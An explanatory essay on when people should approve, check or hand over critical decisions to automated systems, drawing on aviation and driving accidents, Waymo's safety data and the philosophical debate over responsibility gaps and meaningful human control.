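In the worked example, someone who approved all 1,000 outputs would have to find 29 errors among them. With deferral, the same person sees 100 cases, of which the machine would have got 20 wrong, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker. The machine can also hide its answer so that the answer doesn't anchor the person.

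The drawback is that the person never gets an easy case. A radiologist who sees only doubtful scans may tire faster and gradually lose a sense of what a normal scan looks like. None of the trials above tested for these effects.

Because the AI in MASAI sends the riskiest scans elsewhere, the scans left for a single radiologist contain even fewer cancers than usual. Experiments on rare targets suggest that this should make each remaining cancer easier to miss, and there is no second reader to catch it. The trial's results suggest that any loss in detection was small or that the AI's marks made up for it.

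Background checking is likely to work best where people make many mistakes, because a larger share of its warnings will be justified. Suppose clinicians make errors in 100 of 1,000 visits, and the machine flags 60 of those along with 5% of the visits without errors. It produces 105 warnings, and more than half are justified. If clinicians make only ten errors and the machine flags the same proportions, it produces about 56 warnings, of which only six are justified.

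Background checking also fails more safely than deferral. If the machine stops detecting problems, the clinic returns to its previous standard of care, unless the clinicians have come to depend on the warnings. If deferral software becomes overconfident, patients get wrong answers that no person has checked. But background checking doesn't save work, because a person still has to make every decision. That makes it a poor solution to a shortage of radiologists, which is one of the main reasons hospitals want AI to read scans.

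## Letting the machine act when seconds count

A radiologist can leave a doubtful scan until the afternoon, but a driver whose car is about to hit a stopped lorry cannot wait. A person can prevent an accident only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

If the left side is larger, even an alert and skilled person will be too late. Requiring approval makes this worse, because the car would hit the lorry while the driver was still reading a request to brake. A person on the loop can't step in quickly enough either. People can still decide in advance what the machine may do and afterwards examine what it did.

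Most of the evidence about letting machines act when seconds count comes from aircraft. The systems described here are conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from data. They are evidence about who should have authority when time is short, but not about how reliable machine learning is.

### How long a driver needs to take over

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, reviews studies that measured how quickly drivers take over.

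| What the driver does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Responds to an emergency | 1.2 to 15 seconds |
| Takes over at their own pace | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Steers steadily again after taking over | 35 to 40 seconds |

At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car travels 36 metres in 1.2 seconds and 450 metres in 15 seconds. It travels more than a kilometre before the driver is steering steadily again. A fast response isn't necessarily safe, because most errors happen in the first seconds after the driver takes over.

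One study in the review found that drivers given eight seconds' warning performed about as well as people who had been driving all along. Another put the necessary warning at seven seconds. To give that much warning at the same speed, the car would have to detect the problem 210 metres ahead, and if it doesn't detect the problem at all, the driver gets no warning.

The wide range of times matters more than the average. If a carmaker allows just enough time for the typical driver, up to half of drivers will have too little, so Banks and colleagues want designers to plan for the slowest drivers as well.

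### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that moment. At about 35 seconds, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and the two planes' systems coordinate their instructions so that one plane goes up and the other down.

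The table gives the sequence from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
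| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending.

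The controller was working alone and moving between two radar screens about three metres apart. Maintenance that night had disabled his main telephone line and a visual alarm for planes that came too close to each other. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was busy with a third plane. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. The Boeing's operator used American guidance, which gave priority to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

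The FAA states that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. They might also have missed each other if both had ignored it. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, and by the time of the collision the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below the altitude both planes had been flying at. The danger came from one crew obeying TCAS while the other obeyed the controller.

Something similar had happened over Japan in January 2001. A controller who had confused two flights told a Boeing 747 to descend, and its crew followed the controller's instruction although TCAS called for a climb. The other plane was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The crews saw each other in time to swerve, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

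The German investigators recommended in October 2002 that TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets international flying rules, then strengthened its procedures, effective 27 November 2003. Under these procedures, pilots should follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, even if the controller tells them to.

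This makes sense because TCAS issues an instruction only when the controller's usual methods of keeping planes apart have failed or are about to. It can also coordinate two crews in a few seconds without a radio conversation. Controllers direct traffic the rest of the time, but in the last half-minute before a possible collision, the usual roles are reversed and TCAS selects the maneuver for the pilots to carry out.

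### The F-16 that pulls itself up

A tight turn in an F-16 fighter can drain enough blood from the pilot's brain to make them pass out. They then can't carry out an instruction, and at low altitude the jet may hit the ground before they wake up. Other pilots crash because they lose track of which way is up. Air Force Magazine reported that flying a working aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

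Engineers had tried six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An incapacitated pilot could not respond to a warning, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

In 2014 the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It compares a jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

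To decide when Auto GCAS should take over, engineers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up as late as they were willing to. The pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system therefore waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. That is too late for a pilot to recover alone, but it means the system rarely interferes with a pilot who is still in control.

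The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system gave it three aims, in order of priority: to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way and to prevent collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that its lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. Their trust matters because pilots can turn the system off, and might do so if it annoyed them.

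#### How the pilot can override it

As a crash approaches, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other and meet when the system is about to act. The pilot can avoid a takeover by pulling up first.

The pilot can stop a recovery by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, according to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page about the system's flight tests from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The pilot can also pull up harder than the system does, but cannot roll the jet. The test team originally let pilots override everything because pilots insisted on having the final say. The team changed its mind after finding that a wrong movement lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

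#### How many lives it has saved

In a well-documented case from 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the instructor, in another jet, repeatedly shouted at the student to recover. The student's jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, and was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled it up.

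Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16, so it has an interest in this count, and counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered without the system. The first pilot it saved was conscious and helped with the pull-up. In two rescues in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the recovery and helped to finish it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the system saved both their lives.

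Auto GCAS has already saved more than the ten lives the Air Force expected it to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would also put the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

Pilots might take more risks if they come to expect a rescue. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how low they can fly. They found no evidence that pilots were doing this, but they only interviewed test pilots and did not measure how anyone flew.

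### The 737 MAX crashes

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without waiting for the pilots, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software, called MCAS, lowered the nose when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots used switches on their controls to bring it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after they released the switches. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a false reading from one sensor also set off MCAS.

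Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches, but these also turned off the electric motor, the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. A different Lion Air crew had used the switches the day before the first crash, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. After the electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

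Before the first crash, Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilot manual. It had assumed that a crew would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In 2020, US congressional investigators reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Ten seconds would not be unusual for a driver taking over a partly automated car in an emergency.

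Regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019. The United States let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the controls. Pilots now also practise for such failures in a simulator.

### Why the results were so different

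The table compares the three systems, with TCAS and MCAS as they were at the time of the accidents.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Signals exchanged between two aircraft | Satellite and inertial navigation, with a terrain map | One sensor, although the plane had two |
| Task | Instructs crews to climb or descend shortly before a collision | Pulls up in the last second before a crash | Lowers the nose whenever the sensor reads too high |
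| Override | Pilots fly the manoeuvre and can ignore it | Switch or firm push | Switches stop it briefly, and cut-out switches stop it fully |
| Training | Airlines taught opposite rules | Pilots know the manoeuvre and see it coming | Manual did not mention it |
| Testing | Trial use by several countries' authorities | 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights | No simulator test of all the alarms a failed sensor sets off |

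Using a second sensor would have made the biggest difference to the MAX. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000 (an invented figure), and the two fail independently. Software that acts only when both readings are high would then act wrongly on one flight in ten billion. If the sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is right, but it can do nothing and leave the flying to the pilots.

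Auto GCAS had no failures in 1,670 test pull-ups. If the tests were typical of real use, the true failure rate is very probably below one in 500. This is good evidence for a system that acts only when the pilot is about to die, since even a much higher failure rate would be better than certain death. Software that might push the nose down on any ordinary flight would need much more testing.

An easy override isn't always safer. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew could ignore TCAS without touching a switch, and they did, with fatal results. But the 737 MAX pilots needed to overrule MCAS and found it too hard.

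More invented figures show why both can be true. Suppose a machine acts in 1,000 emergencies and is right in 990 of them. People who can overrule it stop eight of the ten wrong actions, but also stop 5% of the right ones. Failures would then rise from ten to about 52. But the machine's mistakes may not be spread evenly. If a sensor is broken, the machine may be wrong every time it acts on that flight, so the crew needs a way to switch it off completely.

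Auto GCAS deals with this fairly well. The pilot can cancel the recovery with a deliberate push of the stick or one press of a switch, but a panicked or confused movement of the stick won't cancel it. The system also acts once and then returns control, so even a false activation would be over in seconds.

We can't tell from three systems how much each of these differences contributed. But MCAS lacked most of the protections that Auto GCAS had, so the MAX crashes aren't evidence against all automatic action in emergencies.

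### Cars that need a watching driver

Partly automated cars often leave the hardest moments to a person who has had nothing to do. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver did nothing to avoid the lorry. Banks and colleagues report that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although its display showed an instruction to keep them there.

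A driver who has watched the car drive without trouble for half an hour has little reason to expect it to fail now. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, but a driver may have only a second or two to respond.

There is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, reported on crashes of BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that it prevented them. The same group has found clear benefits from emergency braking, which has one narrow task and needs no supervision. Cars that only warned the driver had about 25% fewer rear-end crashes, and cars that also braked automatically had about 50% fewer. Automatic action also worked in the F-16, where warnings failed.

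These comparisons are observational, and people who buy cars with more safety features may drive differently. The results also cover partial automation from several years ago, so newer systems may do better, especially those with cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road.

### Cars without a driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis. It can't rely on a passenger to take over within seconds, so its cars have to handle emergencies themselves.

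Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, according to the company's latest analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the same percentage for the 220 million miles up to March, a difference of 707 injury crashes. This implies that Waymo's cars had about 155 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 860.

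Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It counts every crash its cars are involved in, no matter who was at fault, including when another driver hits a Waymo car from behind while it is waiting at a light. Waymo (2025) leaves out Atlanta and Mountain View, where the company's cars had driven too few miles for a useful comparison.

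The company ran the analysis and benefits from a good result, but outsiders can check much of it. The company must report crashes to the federal government, and it publishes its data and methods. Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. An 82% difference is also hard to explain by small faults in the method.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old, and many of the cars are old. Waymo might compare less favorably with a sober, experienced driver in a new car with emergency braking. But the average driver is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because they share the road with all of these drivers and may replace some of their trips.

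Driverless cars haven't yet driven far enough for us to know how often they kill people. Banks and colleagues cite an estimate that a driverless car would need to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 99% confident that it has fewer of them than people do. This implies that people have about one fatal crash per 65 million miles, since a car that was no safer would have about a 1% chance (e^(−300/65)) of covering 300 million miles without one. Waymo's 270 million miles are just short of that distance, and any fatal crash would raise the distance needed.

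These results also do not show that driverless cars are safer than partly automated ones, because Waymo compares its taxis with average drivers, mostly in cities, while the studies of partial automation compared similar private cars. Nobody has tested both kinds of car on the same roads against the same drivers.

### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Several had driven into active construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

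Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars can still use city streets.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they don't appear in its crash statistics, even though a car among construction workers could easily have killed someone. Waymo has also compared its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, so its results are a poor guide to freeway driving, where speeds are higher. The 82% figure is therefore compatible with the regulator's order.

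The incidents required a different skill from emergency braking. To stay behind the patrol vehicle, a car has to recognise that an officer is deliberately holding traffic back, even when there is plenty of room to pass. A human driver would usually understand this and have several seconds to act on it.

Waymo will continue to test on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A person watching from the driver's seat may well stop a car from entering a construction zone visible far ahead, but is less likely to prevent a sudden collision. Even a trained safety driver did not stop an Uber test car from killing a pedestrian in 2018.

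The regulator had more time than any driver, so it could look at several incidents together and recognise a pattern. It could then bar every Waymo car from the state's freeways with a single order, which no regulator could do to human drivers who keep making a particular mistake.

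## The case for keeping people responsible for critical decisions

The case for keeping people in charge of critical decisions is partly about avoiding mistakes, but mainly about having somebody to answer for them when a patient, a prisoner or a dead soldier's parents want that. For example, California's regulator could order every Waymo car off the state's freeways, but it could not blame a car for driving among construction workers.

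People who make this case appeal to blame, human dignity, democracy and the reasons that the powerful owe to those they affect. These arguments have different weaknesses, and some don't require a person to make every decision.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for what happened only if they had control over it and knew, or could have found out, the relevant facts. A nurse who gives the wrong drug is to blame if she ignored a clear label, but not if the pharmacy put the wrong drug in the bottle, because she couldn't have known. She also isn't to blame if a pump she had no power to stop delivered the drug.

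*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how people apply these conditions to ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how its product will behave and passes control to the user through the manual. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody lighting a candle expects that.

A machine that learns while it works can create what Matthias calls a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's action to be fairly blamed for it. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The building's owner did nothing wrong. Neither did the manufacturer, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and a system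 that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

He doesn't think a human checker solves the problem. Another of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a clinic had an expert to verify the diagnoses, it wouldn't need the software.

The argument is weaker against much of today's medical software, which stays the same until its maker updates it. A hospital can test the exact version it will use and learn how often it is wrong, even though the hospital can't predict what the software will do with a particular scan.

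Matthias dismisses that kind of knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out a failure. But people often take responsibility for risks they know only as percentages. A doctor who prescribes a drug that harms one patient in 100 can't tell which patient it will be, but is still responsible for deciding that the risk was worth taking. In the same way, whoever installed the lift could be held responsible for choosing a system with a known failure rate, even though nobody chose to strand the executive.

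### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has a reason for the attack, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft made the decision.

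The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If the aircraft learns from experience, it may also make choices the programmers couldn't foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the officer for choices he or she didn't control. He agrees that an officer can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. An artillery officer, for example, accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for it when they do.

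The only remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. To punish it, a court would have to make it suffer in a way that could move us to pity. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be able to suffer that way. If one could, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and armies want such weapons so that they can avoid losing soldiers.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control but are too young to blame.

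Sparrow's argument requires a machine that is independent enough to excuse the officer but not independent enough to be guilty itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that this reasoning rests on an incoherent assumption, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. A further objection is that if the machine's "choice" is the output of a program that people wrote, trained and tested, the officer seems responsible for it in the same way as for a shell that may go astray.

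The comparison with child soldiers may also count against Sparrow. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15, so an adult who recruits and arms them is guilty even without controlling each shot. A court could likewise try an officer for sending out a weapon that nobody had good reason to trust. But the charge would not be murdering the prisoners, and Sparrow could fairly say that nobody would be held responsible for the murders.

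### Answering to the people affected

Sparrow also argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, whether or not anyone is punished. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them, in his words, "like vermin". A prisoner refused parole or a patient refused treatment has a similar claim to an explanation, even if the decision was correct.

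A machine can supply part of an account of a decision, and its record of what it considered may be fuller than a frightened soldier could give from memory. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) calls this traceability and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log can show that an aircraft gave a high score to the burden of guarding prisoners, but only a person can apologise to a widow or defend that score to her.

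People's explanations can also be incomplete. The Israeli parole judges gave written reasons for their rulings, apparently unaware that a prisoner's place in the queue predicted the outcome. If the time since the last break influenced a ruling, the judge's explanation was sincere but left out one of the causes.

A judge can at least listen to an objection, admit a mistake and reverse the ruling. The head of a parole service could do the same for a decision made by software, if they understood the decision well enough and had the power to overturn it. So this argument requires a person who can explain and correct each decision, but it doesn't clearly require that person to have made it.

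### Dignity

A stricter argument, based on dignity, is that it is wrong to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe this view, which the Holy See and others hold, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. On this view, somebody should at least grasp that the target is a human being before killing him. A soldier can also recognise a reason for mercy that no rule mentions.

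But much ordinary killing in war already fails this test. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider anyone as an individual. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) compares two operators. One targets a man because he is in enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a base. The other tells a machine to target anyone in an area who fits that description. Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two if the information is equally good.

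In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow granted that most of the existing objections don't rule out autonomous weapons in certain limited roles against particular kinds of target, though he thought their use against infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He also examined the idea that such weapons are evil in themselves, and concluded that its foundations are weaker than critics have claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

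I find the argument most persuasive when a decision is made against someone, such as when a state kills or imprisons a person. A woman whose mammogram is read only by a machine has little reason to feel insulted, since she and the hospital both want to find any tumour.

### Democratic authority

The law gives a parole board the power to keep someone in prison, and citizens can change the law. If the board handed its decisions to a company's model, the company's choices about training data would help determine how dangerous a prisoner must be to stay locked up. Nobody voted for those choices, and the board may not know what they were.

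A parliament could fix much of this by authorising the model in law, requiring the company to publish how it works, and reserving parliament's right to withdraw it. Speed cameras already issue penalties under rules that legislators chose, and few people think democracy requires a police officer to watch each car.

But the right to withdraw a system is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. After ten years, the board may have no members who have ever judged a case. Bainbridge feared the same loss of skill in industrial plants. The democratic argument therefore gives some reason to keep people practising, even where a machine makes most decisions.

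### Responsibility further up the chain

The most common reply to the responsibility gap is that somebody chose to use the machine. Filler compares an autonomous weapon to a ship that collides with another while its captain is asleep. The US Navy may still relieve the captain of command, because a captain's job includes building a crew that can act responsibly without supervision. On this view, a commander who sends out a weapon delegates the task but remains responsible for it, and any gap in responsibility comes from a choice or a failure by the institution.

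This meets the two conditions for blame better than it first appears to. The captain could not control the steering at three in the morning, but did control who was on watch and how well they had trained. Similarly, a commander can decide where a weapon may operate, what it may attack and for how long. Filler argues that it is already wrong to use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably predict how it will behave.

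The reply is weaker if everybody did their job. The engineers could test the weapon thoroughly and the commander could use it only as intended, and it might still kill a family in circumstances that no reasonable test would have included. It may be fair to remove the commander, since that risk comes with the job, but prison would be unjust.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. This would give victims' relatives somebody to face, and the office-holder would have a strong motive to demand good tests before signing. However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as a volunteer who offered to serve a murderer's sentence would still be innocent.

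### When nobody is to blame

Some responsibility gaps may be acceptable. Matthias himself describes an ordinary one, in which an engineer on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society shares the cost, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance.

Sparrow also accepts that war includes accidental deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed, but he objects to weapons that *typically* cause such deaths. This distinction is sensible, and it makes the seriousness of the gap depend partly on what share of the deaths nobody can be blamed for. If investigators could trace 95 of 100 wrongful deaths caused by a weapon to carelessness by a commander or manufacturer, the other five would look like accidents. If they could trace only five, the army would be using a weapon that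 typically kills people wrongfully without anyone being responsible.

Blame also has uses that insurance can't replace. A surgeon who may have to explain a death has a reason to be careful. If a hospital could attribute every error to its software and let an insurer pay, it would have less reason to look for errors.

### The cost in lives

Keeping a person involved in each decision may also kill people. Davidovic argues that if a weapon is safer without an operator, safety is no reason to keep one. Filler goes further and writes that a commander who rejects a more precise system for a worse human process has accepted avoidable deaths to feel innocent.

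Suppose a military campaign involves 10,000 strikes. If an officer decides each one, 100 hit civilians by mistake, and if a machine decides, 60 do. Keeping the officer in charge would mean 40 more mistaken strikes. A civilian in the area who didn't know where the bombs would fall would have good reason to prefer the machine, even though an officer could explain each death afterwards.

The trade-off is this severe only if no one but the officer could answer for a strike. If the general who approved the machine fully understood how it was likely to fail, and can really be held responsible for its 60 errors, the army can have most of the accountability and still save the 40.

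The case for letting a machine decide also depends on knowing that it makes fewer errors than people. Waymo can count crashes over millions of miles on public roads. An army has far less data about battle, its enemy is trying to fool the machine, and it may never learn who was killed. Arkin hoped that future robots would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but no military campaign has yet provided the data to compare them.

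### The token approver

Having a person approve every decision does not guarantee that someone can fairly be held responsible. The conditions that make it unfair to blame a distant commander can also excuse an approver. The analysts who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system flagged had some control, because they could refuse a strike, but they could hardly have known whether the system was right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person in the loop may have too little information or too few options to influence the result.

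In 2007, Sparrow described fighter aircraft in which software would combine the sensor data and show the pilot simple icons for friend and enemy. A pilot who fires at an "enemy" icon makes the final decision, but the important judgement came earlier, when the software chose the icon.

Testing can make the operator's approval even less meaningful. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a targeting system whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers now correctly agree with the machine. After many such changes, the whole setup leads the operator to say yes, which raises the question of how much control the operator still has.

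Removing a misleading detail can also help someone judge well, so this objection goes a little too far. A radiologist with a clearer screen, for example, isn't less in control. The developers could check whether the operators are still judging the targets by planting wrong ones and counting how many the operators refuse. If the operators accept wrong targets as readily as right ones, their approval shouldn't count as a decision.

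Token approvers are sometimes to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the idea that people have a duty to check, before they start, whether a system will let them do their job properly. An analyst who realises that 20 seconds is too short and says nothing has failed in that duty. The officer who set the pace has failed in it too, probably more seriously.

### Tracking and tracing

If putting a person in the loop isn't enough, we need another account of what control requires. Campaigners and diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for more than a decade, often without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and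 is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug isn't responding to reasons, and someone who has been brainwashed is deciding in a way that isn't their own.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, and to keep doing so if the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs almost perfectly. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in it. The program would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the right thing even when its answers were correct.

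**Tracing** requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The person understands that others may justly blame them for those effects.

Tracing requires the same person to understand what a system can do and to accept responsibility for its use. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander will take responsibility for using it. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both conditions, so there is a responsibility gap.

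The two conditions for meaningful control do not require a person in the loop, and meeting them does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime is guilty because the commander has meaningful control over the weapon.

#### The conditions in a screening clinic

A hospital might use software to send "all clear" letters to women with low-risk mammograms, without a radiologist reading the scans. The relevant moral reason is that no woman should get an all clear if a competent doctor would have wanted more tests. The software tracks this reason if its score depends on signs of cancer in the breast and would change if those signs did. If it has instead learned to recognise one clinic's scanner, it will fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, as the program with the huskies did when its images changed.

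Tracing requires someone at the hospital, such as the head of radiology, who has seen how the software performed on similar women, knows which cancers it tends to miss and accepts that a patient may hold her to account. Tracing fails if the manufacturer knows the software has trouble with new scanners but expects the hospital to check, while the head of radiology accepts responsibility but believes the software works with any scanner.

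Testing the software on the new scanner and reading a random sample of the cleared scans would help with both problems, although most letters would still go out without a doctor's approval. Having a radiologist sign the letters without reading them would not fix either problem.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and they acknowledge that people will disagree about whose reasons count. Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and effects. Thorough testing can provide a good deal of that understanding for a large AI model, even though nobody fully understands how one works inside.

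### Trying to measure control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure meaningful human control in an experiment. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds, the team asked 21 people with no medical background to act as doctors in a simulated pandemic. In each round, participants had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds) or home.

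Participants first worked alone, then tried three ways of working with an AI agent, in random order. The agent either gave advice, handled the patients they assigned to it, or decided about every patient by itself after they had told it their moral priorities.

The researchers divided control into three parts and measured each separately.

| Kind of control | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
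| Subjective | Participants rated their own control and how content they were with the decisions | No significant difference between the arrangements |
| Normative | A medical expert judged which decisions fitted the ethical guidelines | Best when people and the agent divided the patients, then with advice |
| Moral | Researchers compared decisions with values that participants had stated earlier | No relationship in any arrangement |

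When the agent decided alone, participants reported feeling less burdened by the moral choices, but not significantly less in control. The decisions fitted the guidelines less often than when the agent advised participants or divided the work with them, and no more often than when participants worked without it. This gives some reason to doubt that people can tell from how they feel whether they are in control, though 21 participants are too few to rule out a real difference in how much control they felt.

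The measure of moral control failed. Van den Bosch and colleagues think its abstract questions about age or marriage didn't capture what people value when a patient is in front of them. The guidelines were also an imperfect standard. Some participants put a very ill but fit patient on the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker, which broke the guidelines for that patient but could help the group as a whole.

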